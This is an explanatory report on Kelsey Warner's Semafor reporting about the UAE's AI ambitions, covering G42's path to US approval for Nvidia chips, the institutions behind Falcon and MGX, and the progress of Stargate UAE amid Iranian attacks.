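# Kelsey Warner's reporting on the UAE's AI strategy, MGX, Falcon and Stargate UAE

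## Who is Kelsey Warner, and what does the UAE want from AI?

Kelsey Warner is a journalist in Abu Dhabi who covers business and technology in the Gulf for Semafor, an American news company. Abu Dhabi is the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates, and holds most of the country's oil. Its government wants to make the UAE a major power in artificial intelligence. State-backed companies are buying American AI chips, taking stakes in foreign AI developers and building a very large data center, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and its partners. A government institute trains its own language models, the Falcon series. Much of this depends on private talks between a few Emirati officials, American companies and the US government, so outsiders rely heavily on reporters who know the people involved. Warner was interviewing the heads of Emirati AI institutions in early 2021,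 almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Warner had lived and worked in Abu Dhabi for nearly a decade when The Circuit, a news site on business in the Middle East, published a short biography of her as its UAE editor. She had written for Forbes Middle East about the region's first unicorns (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) and the billionaire families behind its conglomerates. She had then become founding editor of the Future section of The National, an English-language newspaper in Abu Dhabi, where she also wrote a weekly technology newsletter and co-hosted the business podcast. She has a master's degree from Columbia University's journalism school. In September 2024 she joined Semafor Gulf for its first edition, in which Smith (2024), Semafor's editor-in-chief, credited her and the technology editor Reed Albergotti with breaking the news of a deal between the chipmaker Nvidia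 and G42, Abu Dhabi's state-linked AI company.

AI is only part of Warner's beat. In June 2026, about a third of the 18 stories on her Semafor author page, *Kelsey Warner*, were about AI. Others covered an aircraft hangar, a cocoa trading hub and a failed "super app".

### How to read her stories

Semafor divides its longer articles under fixed headings. The new facts come first, under "The Scoop" or "The News", and "Know More" adds background and detail. A section under the reporter's own name, here "Kelsey's view", has Warner's analysis, and "Room for Disagreement" has the case against it, often in the words of someone who believes it. So a reader can usually separate what Warner found out from what she thinks about it. For example, a forecast under "Kelsey's view" is hers, but one under "The Scoop" probably comes from a source, and it's worth asking which one. Most of her pieces are short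 news items without these headings, and a line of context in one of those is weak evidence of her opinion.

When Warner reports on unannounced deals, she often relies on anonymous sources close to the talks. Such a source can establish that talks are under way and roughly what one side is asking for. But readers can't check the account, and the source may gain from the leak, so the claim becomes much stronger once an official announcement or a second outlet confirms it. Company spokespeople are easier to hold to their words, but they establish only the company's official position, which may not match what it does. Interviews with executives are good evidence of what they intend, but much weaker evidence of whether it is working. In a June 2026 story about AIQ, an AI company that came out of G42 and the state oil company ADNOC, Warner put the company's "use cases" in oil and gas at nearly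 300. That is presumably AIQ's own count, and a use case could be anything from a trial to a product that customers pay for.

An older story has the same limits. In *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source*, Warner (2023) covered a dispute over whether companies should give such models away. She reported that Google and OpenAI kept theirs closed for fear of misuse, and that supporters of open release thought closed systems held back innovation. To explain what Abu Dhabi hoped to gain, she quoted Faisal Al Bannai, who runs the government research council behind Falcon, and Ebtesam Almazrouei, a director at the institute that built it. They could explain the purpose of the release, but only outside developers could say whether they found the model useful, and it was too early to ask them.

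Reporters in the UAE also work under stricter laws than their colleagues in the United States. A 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime makes it an offence to spread false news online, and a 2023 media law requires outlets to respect the system of government and its symbols. The National belongs to International Media Investments, a company of Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, who is a vice president of the UAE and a brother of its president. Semafor has no such owner, but it holds events in the Gulf where people it covers appear on stage. The photograph with Warner's AIQ story shows AIQ's chief executive at one of these events, Semafor Gulf Live. Smith wrote in 2024 that friends assumed he was visiting the Gulf to raise money, and that he answered, "No, we're chasing the story." Because he is an editor vouching for his own company, his answer is weak evidence either way.

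None of this is evidence that anyone has softened one of Warner's stories. It probably affects her sources more. Emirati officials and employees have good reasons to keep criticism to themselves, so a reader can't conclude much from its absence.

### Who owns and runs what

The same few institutions appear in nearly all of Warner's AI stories, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Institution | What it does | Owners or founders | Who leads it |
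|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Builds data centers and AI products | Investors include Mubadala, Microsoft, Silver Lake and the Dalio Family Office | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed (chair), Peng Xiao (chief executive) |
| MGX | Buys stakes in AI developers and data centers | Mubadala and G42 founded it in 2024 | Sheikh Tahnoon (chair) |
| Mubadala | Invests the state's money, as a sovereign wealth fund | Government of Abu Dhabi | Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed (chair), Khaldoon Al Mubarak (chief executive) |
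| Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC) | Directs government research | Government of Abu Dhabi | Faisal Al Bannai (secretary general) |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Does applied research and makes the Falcon models | Part of ATRC | Najwa Aaraj (chief executive) |

The most important person here is Sheikh Tahnoon, another brother of the president. Gulf News' *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* identifies him as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser. He also chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which Abu Dhabi set up in 2024. According to Peng Xiao's biography on Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi's website, the council develops and carries out the emirate's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment, and Xiao is a member. So Sheikh Tahnoon oversees AI policy and chairs both the company that buys the chips and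 the fund that invests in the chips' biggest users. When a source tells Warner what "Abu Dhabi" wants, it may be impossible to tell whether the government or a company wants it.

Descriptions of who controls G42 vary. G42's website names its four outside investors but doesn't give the size of their stakes. Fortune (2024) described the company as under Sheikh Tahnoon's control. One of Warner's former colleagues wrote in a 2025 newsletter from The Circuit (lead item *Dubai Future Foundation's Belhoul goes full speed ahead*) that Royal Group, Tahnoon's private conglomerate, leads G42 and that Mubadala backs it. These accounts are compatible, and "state-linked" is about as exact as the public evidence allows.

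ATRC and TII are somewhat separate from the companies. Al Bannai came to ATRC from the security business. According to Inc. Arabia, he launched the cybersecurity company DarkMatter in 2014, took charge of the state defence group EDGE in 2019 and moved to ATRC when the UAE created it in 2020. There is still some overlap, as Mansoor Al Mansoori, who runs G42's international arm, sits on ATRC's board and on Abu Dhabi's Executive Council.

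### What officials say they want

The official plans come from a different part of the state, the federal government. In October 2017 it made Omar Al Olama minister of state for artificial intelligence, the first such post in the world, and in July 2020 it added the digital economy and remote work to his job. Al Olama told Al-Monitor (2019) that the UAE needed "to take the lead" in AI. By then the cabinet had adopted a long-term plan, which The National (2025) dates to early 2019.

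That plan is the UAE government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*. Its headline goal shifts a little from page to page. In his foreword Al Olama wants the UAE to be "one of the leading nations in AI by 2031", while the summary has it becoming "the world leader". A later passage narrows the ambition to fields where the country already has an advantage, and five sectors get priority: energy, logistics, tourism, healthcare and cybersecurity. Eight objectives follow. They are to:

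- build a reputation as a destination for AI
- use AI to strengthen the priority sectors
- develop a fertile environment for AI companies
- adopt AI in government services
- attract and train workers
- bring in leading researchers to work with industry
- provide data and infrastructure, so that the country can serve as a test bed
- ensure strong governance and effective regulation

In his foreword, Al Olama also promises "up to AED 335 billion in extra growth", or about $91 billion. This figure is closer to a ceiling than a forecast. The government's analysts used the UAE's national accounts to work out how much more each industry could produce if it automated everything that the technology of the time allowed. The total came to 26% more output. They compared this with an estimate by the consultancy PwC, which expected AI to add AED 353 billion to the economy by 2030, or 13.6% of GDP. The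 analysts call the similarity between the two totals almost a coincidence, because PwC projected yearly productivity growth and they did not. The baselines also differ. PwC's total is slightly larger but only about half as big a share of the economy, so PwC must have assumed an economy roughly twice the size.

The strategy attributed AED 91 billion of the expected gains to resources and utilities, so it was partly a plan to get more out of the energy industry. The UAE's wish for income from outside oil is clearer in other texts. The government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, from October 2017, already aimed to create a new market "with high economic value". Warner wrote in her 2023 Falcon story that TII's work was a critical part of the effort to reduce the country's reliance on oil exports. The government's *The UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy*,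 which the cabinet approved in October 2024, calls AI a "catalyst for economic diversification".

In early 2021, Warner interviewed Eric Xing, a computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon University who had just become president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The university was still small, having just admitted its first class of 13 doctoral and 65 master's students. In *MBZUAI president lays out bold vision*, Xing said he wanted to put the UAE "on the map of AI superpowers", a goal he called "very simple to say but very hard to execute". He planned to concentrate on a few fields, starting with machine learning and computer vision, and hoped that graduates would become engineers, executives and officials in the UAE as well as professors. He also rejected the idea that the United States and China dominated AI, pointing out that Google's models depended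 on university-trained people. Xing emphasised talent, while Warner's later stories are much more about chips and electricity, where a new entrant has a harder time.

Officials also want a say in the rules. In May 2023 Al Olama called for a global coalition to police AI, and compared this oversight to the monitoring of uranium enrichment. He argued that a small country can't protect itself with domestic law, because even with the best safeguards at home, a failure in China, the United States or Britain would harm people in the UAE. His argument appeared in a story by The National (2023), which the paper's author page for Warner lists among her work. The story mistakenly calls Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, the head of Microsoft. Three weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came to Abu Dhabi. Warner (2023) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman backed a similar idea, a body like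 the International Atomic Energy Agency, and praised the UAE for talking about AI "since before it was cool".

When Altman told a Dubai audience in February 2024 that the UAE could lead the discussion on global AI policy, he was also looking for Middle Eastern investors in a chip venture, as Fortune noted. The nuclear comparison is also awkward for his hosts, because inspectors of that kind would presumably need to track large concentrations of AI chips, including Abu Dhabi's. By July 2026 Al Olama was emphasizing access. At a UN meeting in Geneva, The National (2026) reported, he said that AI must be open to "the many ... not just the few" and that its infrastructure should be spread around the world. That is a reasonable view about fairness, and it also suits a country that is building data centers.

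Officials also use the word "sovereignty" a lot. In *Peng Xiao*, an undated Oxford Business Group interview, the G42 chief said that the UAE had to become "an independent, sovereign state in the digital domain" and described a long move from an extractive economy to a knowledge-based one. The economy minister, Abdullah bin Touq Al Marri, made a similar point at a Dubai trade fair in October 2025. Dayanand (2025), in *Like defence, AI a matter of 'national sovereignty'*, wrote that the UAE gives AI budgets on a par with defence, but the minister is quoted as saying only that countries spend on defence and cybersecurity and have to spend on AI too.

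Xiao stated the economic aim most directly at the Dubai AI Festival on October 26, 2026, when he said the UAE had a chance to reinvent itself as an exporter of intelligence instead of energy, according to *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026). The 2031 strategy already looked forward to a nation "building and exporting" AI, but it meant products that local talent would develop and license abroad. In Al-Ittihad's *الرئيس التنفيذي لمجموعة «G42»: الإمارات تتجه من تصدير الطاقة إلى تصدير الذكاء* (2026), an Arabic report from the same week, Xiao bases his case on the country's computing capacity and infrastructure, and on growing world demand for AI. This is much closer to the oil business, in which the country invests heavily in plant at home and sells the output abroad. Xiao's own company sells what he is describing, so he is hardly a neutral judge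 of whether it will work.

The UAE doesn't make the equipment it needs for AI. Hakim Hacid, a chief researcher at TII, is unusually direct about this for an insider. In *The Gulf pushes for AI independence*, Hacid (2025) names three obstacles for the Gulf states: a shortage of research talent, a lack of good data that reflects local languages and culture, and dependence on foreign technology. He thinks the region is making progress on software, with models such as Falcon. His examples of progress on hardware are data centers, but the advanced chips inside them still come mostly from American companies, which need a US export license to ship them to Abu Dhabi.

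## How did G42 get American approval to buy Nvidia chips?

G42 won approval in stages over about three years, making concessions along the way. It first gave up Chinese investments and equipment, and later agreed to let American officials see more of what its data centers do. By September 2026 it was reportedly discussing the sale of a majority stake to American companies.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 because they could help the Chinese military. In 2023 it extended the rules to the UAE and other countries, for fear that China would get the chips through intermediaries (Fortune, 2025). A dealer could ship chips on to China, which officials call diversion, or a Chinese company could use chips in Abu Dhabi by renting them over the internet. Remote access is harder to police because inspectors can't detect it by counting the chips.

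G42's ties to China gave American officials particular reasons to worry. It had stakes in ByteDance, which created TikTok, and in two Chinese hardware makers, xFusion and Honor. Huawei, a Chinese technology company blacklisted by the US, had supplied servers and other equipment for G42's data centers. US national security officials had also openly criticized links between companies in G42's portfolio and Chinese military and intelligence firms.

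### The break with China

G42 says it sold the stakes in November 2023. The next month its chief executive, Xiao, announced that it would stop buying Huawei hardware, according to Fortune (2023). He told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides. We can't." In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The deal reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance. G42 also needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries.

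The best outside account of G42's break with China is *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It draws on a visit to the UAE in October 2024 and interviews with officials and executives. G42 said it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one representative admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had seen Huawei equipment being removed from the buildings. Microsoft had an interest in saying so because it wanted Washington to approve its deal, but the claim is specific and would have been risky to invent.

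The evidence that G42 gave up its Chinese investments is much weaker. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the holdings had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon. CSIS thought this looked more like a reorganization than a real divestment. The state telecoms company e&, a part-owner of G42's data center builder Khazna, signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024. One senior Emirati strategist told the researchers that complete decoupling from China was "anathema" to the country's policymakers. G42 seems to have removed Chinese technology from its own data centers, but that does not mean the UAE has chosen the US over China.

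### The September 2024 scoop

On September 13, 2024, *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (Albergotti and Warner, 2024) broke the news that earlier that year the US had approved a sale of Nvidia chips to G42 for the first time. The chips included a sizable order of H100s, which were in great demand for training large models, and G42 was only beginning to install them. Since 2023, G42 had also been getting computing power without bringing chips to the UAE, by training its advanced models in California and Texas through a partnership with the American chipmaker Cerebras.

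Much of the story was about how G42 had tried to satisfy American officials. Each measure answers a different threat:

- G42 locked down its new data centers and built them entirely with hardware from Western countries. Chinese-made parts might contain a backdoor, a hidden way in for the manufacturer or its government. In older buildings the company removed every part with ties to China, even unplugged ones.
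- The computing equipment is physically separate from systems such as cooling and security cameras. An attacker who hacked a camera would otherwise have a possible route into the servers.
- The computing systems use encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, so a thief who copied the data couldn't read it. Albergotti and Warner called this "military-level", but many ordinary commercial products meet the same standard.
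- G42 screens workers and visitors, and it doesn't let Chinese nationals work at the sites. This guards against spies and bribed employees. It also screens customers, since a Chinese company could rent chips through a front.
- G42 hired contractors who work for the US Defense Department to attack its defenses, an exercise called red teaming. They look for holes that real intruders could use.
- Monitoring systems record activity inside the data centers in real time. An unusual change in computing load might mean that a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns.

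Albergotti and Warner's article is detailed but thinly sourced. Its only source for the approval is one unnamed person "with knowledge of the matter". Unnamed people familiar with the matter also described the locked-down buildings and the Western-only hardware. The article gives no source for the other measures, and G42 and Nvidia declined to comment. The list of measures closely matches the case G42 later made in public, so whoever supplied it probably wanted to reassure people.

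Other reporting supports the central claim. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported in December that Washington had licensed advanced chips for a facility in the UAE under the Microsoft deal. The license barred access by anyone physically in China, the Chinese government and employees of any organization headquartered there. It also prohibited training models for people from China and other countries in the same restricted group. One of Axios' sources dated the approval to September, but Albergotti and Warner had written on September 13 that the approval they reported came "earlier this year". CSIS also described chips for a facility that Microsoft operated. These reports may describe separate licenses or the same one.

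CSIS researchers also toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 showed them documents listing more than 100 security controls from a US government catalogue, along with extra checks on customers who train the most advanced models. The researchers found the security plausible and typical of commercial data centers, but they couldn't fully verify it. They relied on Semafor's story for the encryption and the hired attackers, so their report doesn't independently confirm either. The report discloses that the UAE government paid travel and accommodation costs for some members of the delegation.

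Their main doubt was whether commercial security is enough. It is designed largely to stop criminals and prevent privacy breaches, and a government like China's can mount a much more serious attack. American data centers have the same weakness. CSIS cited a finding by the research organization RAND that neither AI companies nor cloud providers were protecting model weights well enough.

### Owning chips and hosting them

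The Biden administration issued a much broader policy, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, just before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Japan and Britain were exempt, while China and Russia faced the tightest controls. The UAE was in the middle tier with about 150 other countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and Gulf governments were furious.

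The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, days before the compliance deadline. President Trump then toured the Gulf and agreed to an AI partnership with the UAE. The White House said the UAE had promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion", The Cipher Brief reported. But Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that the administration had yet to disclose, or perhaps even decide, crucial terms. Older rules still required a license for chip sales to the UAE, so G42 had to keep negotiating.

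In October 2025 the US approved chip exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle, but not for G42. Bloomberg reported that the approval followed an Emirati promise to invest in the United States. A G42 spokesperson responded in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) that the company could safely house and own the most advanced chips, calling its security "gold-standard" and saying it exceeded the license conditions.

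It mattered a lot whether G42 owned the chips or only hosted them. When G42 hosts an American company's chips, it supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and earns something like rent. The American company decides who uses the chips, and the US government can hold that company responsible under American law. In late 2024 G42 and Khazna were building three data centers for Microsoft under roughly this arrangement, with a combined capacity of 160 megawatts. If G42 owns the chips, it can train its own models, choose its customers and sell computing power under its own name, but it also becomes responsible for keeping Chinese users out. Hosting alone could earn Abu Dhabi a lot of rent, but Xiao's plan to export intelligence depends on G42 having its own models or computing power to sell.

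Semafor also reported that G42's security already met industry standards, which weakened its bargaining position because it had few improvements left to offer. Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst, suggested that the delay might be due to "bandwidth issues" in the Trump administration.

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy chips with the combined computing power of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that the department would monitor compliance.

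G42 might have expected to wait longer for the newest chips. A year earlier, one of its executives had told CSIS that the US could reasonably keep them to itself for a while, for example six months. But the approval covered only 35,000 chips, far fewer than the 100,000 a year that G42 had sought. That is roughly 7% of the 500,000 or so that the Middle East Institute estimates one gigawatt of computing needs. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive who had flown nearly a million miles between Abu Dhabi and Washington for the talks, was already preparing to go back. The campus would need "a lot more", he said in Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025).

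### Should the US sell?

Supporters of the sales mostly warn about what would happen without them. Microsoft executives told CSIS that Chinese companies would have built the UAE's AI infrastructure if Microsoft hadn't. They also claimed that customers who had built their systems on American cloud services would find it difficult and expensive to switch to Huawei. The Middle East Institute makes a similar case, and adds that American companies could use the Gulf as a base for serving Asia and Africa. Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS's researchers that America's technological lead was the key reason they were willing to give up Chinese AI technology. G42 removed its Huawei equipment, which is consistent with the officials' account.

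It's less clear that American technology would keep the UAE dependent on the US for long. G42 told the same researchers that it wanted to "abstract the silicon away", which means letting customers run their software without caring whose chips it runs on. That would also allow G42 to change suppliers.

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* and CSIS both say that export controls have limited the number and quality of advanced chips China can make. If that's right, the UAE had nowhere but the United States to buy chips on the scale it wanted, and the danger of losing it to Huawei was smaller than Microsoft suggested. Lawfare concludes that Washington should use this leverage to get concessions in return for access.

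Critics also doubt that the US can enforce its conditions. The Center for European Policy Analysis describes the responsible agency as understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped. Remote use is especially hard to check, because someone has to establish who the customers really are and what they are using the chips for.

Even with perfect enforcement, the UAE might be a bad place for so much computing power, because it is an authoritarian state whose interests may move away from Washington's. CSIS points to reports that the cybersecurity company DarkMatter spied on journalists and human rights activists, and that G42 later absorbed much of it. The UAE's air force also trained with China's in Xinjiang in July 2024. If Emirati models become serious competitors, American chips will have helped to build them. CSIS recommended supporting Microsoft-led projects while staying cautious about the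 UAE's wider ambitions. The October 2025 approvals were fairly close to that advice, but the November approval went beyond it.

### From monitoring to American ownership

In February 2026 G42 offered a new framework for tightly controlling the American chips in its data centers, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture". This would let American officials check whether anyone was using G42's chips in breach of export rules, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. A State Department statement in Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) said G42's secure computing environment was already operating, but that the company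 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. It's therefore uncertain how much American officials could see.

The largest change came on July 10, 2026, after the UAE had supported the United States in its war with Iran. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country into an export category with many American allies. This let G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 buy advanced AI chips without a license, along with UAE government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), no other Middle Eastern state had this status, not even Israel.

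Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House, argued that the sales would worsen a chip shortage and slow American AI development, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) objected that the US had given up valuable leverage without getting new security commitments or visible concessions on China. Senate Democrats had already linked chip access to an Emirati investment in a Trump family company, an explanation Helberg rejected.

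Just Security also warned that the limits on remote access by Chinese customers had disappeared, because they had been conditions of the old licenses. This was a serious gap, but the article's phrase "near-unfettered access" overstates what the July rule allowed. Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still needed a license. Approved buyers remained subject to part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts sales according to who will use a product and for what.

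The Commerce Department used part 744 to close much of the gap on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that exporters now need a license if they know chips are for a data center providing significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, counted across linked data centers. Smaller amounts remain possible, and the test depends on what the exporter knows, so customer screening still matters. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the administration stopped enforcing it.

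Under the July rule, G42's own authorization ends on April 6, 2027, unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. G42 and Core42 are expected to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Within days of the rule, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). On September 4, Bloomberg cited unnamed people who said executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was a new company in the United States. TNW, which relayed the report, noted that G42 had made no final decision and had declined to comment on confidential discussions.

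The deadline is in the published rule, but the reports of talks rely on anonymous sources and describe an early stage. A majority sale would also be hard to reconcile with Xiao's talk of digital sovereignty, because Americans would own the company at the center of Abu Dhabi's AI plans. G42 may not have to sell a majority. The July rule doesn't define a "U.S. company", and it lets G42 keep its present owners and apply for a new authorization, which the Commerce secretary must decide on within 30 days. In early December 2026, the current authorization had four months left.

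## What is Stargate UAE, and how far has it come?

Stargate UAE is a data center that G42 is building outside Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle. Its planned capacity is one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of electricity. It is the first part of the UAE–US AI Campus, which G42 plans to expand to five gigawatts. OpenAI promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026. As of early December 2026, nobody had announced that any of it was running, and OpenAI and Oracle were still the only tenants that had publicly committed.

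### The May 2025 announcements

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build it on ten square miles and operate it with several American companies, using nuclear, solar and gas power. The two governments reserved the computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", so the campus was mainly a hosting business for G42. Hyperscalers are the companies that run the biggest cloud data centers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

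A week later OpenAI announced that it would take the first gigawatt. Stargate is OpenAI's program for building data centers. It had launched in the United States that January, and Abu Dhabi was its first site abroad. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners without giving their roles. G42 has since said that it is building the cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). G42's subsidiary Khazna is in charge of construction. TechGist Africa's *G42’s Stargate UAE* reported that Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems. Cisco makes networking equipment, and SoftBank is a Japanese technology investor.

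In return, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centers. OpenAI called the two halves of the deal "dual investments", which suggests that they match, but it gave no amount for the American half. It also mentioned an earlier UAE pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, but that pledge covered far more than AI.

The Commerce Department wrote that nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, and OpenAI wrote "up to half". Warner later put the number at 2.9 billion, about a third. Her figure looks more plausible because most of China's people live outside that radius. Distance probably doesn't matter much for this kind of computing. A signal takes roughly 16 milliseconds to travel 2,000 miles through optical fiber, while a chatbot can take several seconds to write an answer. The UAE's stronger selling points are land, electricity, money and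 good relations with Washington.

### Warner's September scoop

OpenAI was taking one gigawatt of the campus's capacity, which left four for other tenants. At the start of September 2025, Warner reported in Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) that G42 had not signed any of them. It was negotiating with Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and talks with Google and Microsoft were the furthest along. G42 also hoped to get some of the campus's chips from three of Nvidia's American competitors, AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras. G42 owns a stake in Cerebras, so buying its chips would help one of G42's own investments.

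All of this came from one person "with direct knowledge of the talks". The names deserve some caution, because a list of famous prospective tenants is good publicity for G42. The admission that nobody had signed is more believable, since it didn't help G42. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* reports that Talal Al Kaissi of G42 also said on the record that the company was in "deep discussions" with American hyperscalers about the other four gigawatts.

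Six weeks later, Semafor's unsigned *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) went slightly further than Warner's report. It cited the outlet's earlier reporting for "advanced talks" with Google, Microsoft and all three chipmakers. Warner had said only that Google and Microsoft were ahead of the other possible tenants, and that G42 was looking to the chipmakers as suppliers.

The scoop also revealed a plan for "digital embassies". G42 wanted to persuade foreign governments to keep their data in the UAE, partly as a backup in case of natural disasters or cybercrime at home. Storing data there would also be cheaper for countries where land and energy cost more. Estonia already keeps copies of important government records in a data center in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the site embassy-like protections. But Luxembourg is Estonia's ally in the EU and NATO. A government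 that stored its records in Abu Dhabi would have to trust the Emirati state, G42 and probably the American company running the servers. It would also have to rent through an approved provider if the Commerce Department's restriction on customers applied.

In her "Kelsey's view" section, Warner focused on competition from Saudi Arabia. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, planned 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. Its chief executive had told Semafor that its existing data centers and those under construction were sold out. Warner wrote that the UAE was "going all-in on US-made chips", and that American customers would use and resell the computing power. Saudi Arabia also relied on American technology but stayed friendlier with Chinese firms, and had a deal with Lenovo to make servers in the kingdom.

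Warner's description of the UAE fits the campus better than the country as a whole, which had not cut all its ties with Huawei. Her point about Saudi competition has held up well. By September 2026, Amazon had promised up to 50 megawatts for an AI site in Saudi Arabia by 2028, and Microsoft was about to open a group of data centers there. Neither company had publicly taken space on the Abu Dhabi campus.

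The article's "Room for Disagreement" section raised doubts about whether anyone would need so much computing power. OpenAI's GPT-5 had just received mixed reviews, technology shares were volatile, and the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee had written of a "sudden chill in the air". That worry now seems less justified, since in 2026 people building data centers complained that everyone wanted the same equipment at once.

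Warner named OpenAI's partners in the article as MGX, SoftBank and Oracle, but OpenAI's announcement lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. She may have been describing the group behind the American Stargate venture, since MGX was one of its original funders. She also wrote that the one-gigawatt project would be "rolled out sometime in 2026", but OpenAI had promised only a fifth of it by then.

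### How far would 35,000 chips go?

In November 2025 the US let G42 buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. A rough calculation shows how much of the first 200 megawatts they would use.

The New Arab reported that the first phase would probably have 100,000 Nvidia chips. At 200 megawatts, that is 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for cooling and the rest of the building. The Middle East Institute's estimate of about 500,000 chips per gigawatt also works out to 2 kilowatts per chip.

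The answer depends on what "one GB300" means. Nvidia uses the name for a module with two graphics processors and one central processor, but people often use it loosely for a single graphics processor.

| Meaning of one "GB300" | Power per unit | Power for 35,000 | Share of 200 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| One graphics processor | 2 kW | 70 MW | 35% |
| A module with two | 4 kW | 140 MW | 70% |

On either reading, G42's chip allowance was too small to fill even the first phase, but American companies such as Oracle could bring in chips too. After the July 2026 rule, access to chips was probably no longer the main legal obstacle to finishing the site.

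### The Iran war

The war began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces, and in March it damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

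In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video with a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already targeted. The threat was especially bad for the digital embassy plan, since a backup site is supposed to be safer than the original.

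Analysts disagreed about how much the strikes mattered. An article from the Middle East Institute described them as deliberate and "designed to create hesitation", but argued that they had failed because the reasons for building in the Gulf hadn't changed. In July, Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the institute, made a similar case in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (2026). But Daniel Benaim, another fellow there and a former State Department official, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for states that had promoted themselves as safe havens.

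Stephen Minton of the research firm IDC expected Gulf spending on AI to continue in the near term, but told Digitimes that a conflict lasting several months could cause a "disruptive pause" in some investments. The conflict did last that long, with Iran and the United States still exchanging strikes around the start of September. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain. Work in Abu Dhabi continued, but the plan for the rest of the campus changed.

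Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the five-gigawatt project. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. They were also adding drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment to the design. The first phase would go ahead at its current site, with some extra protection from air attacks.

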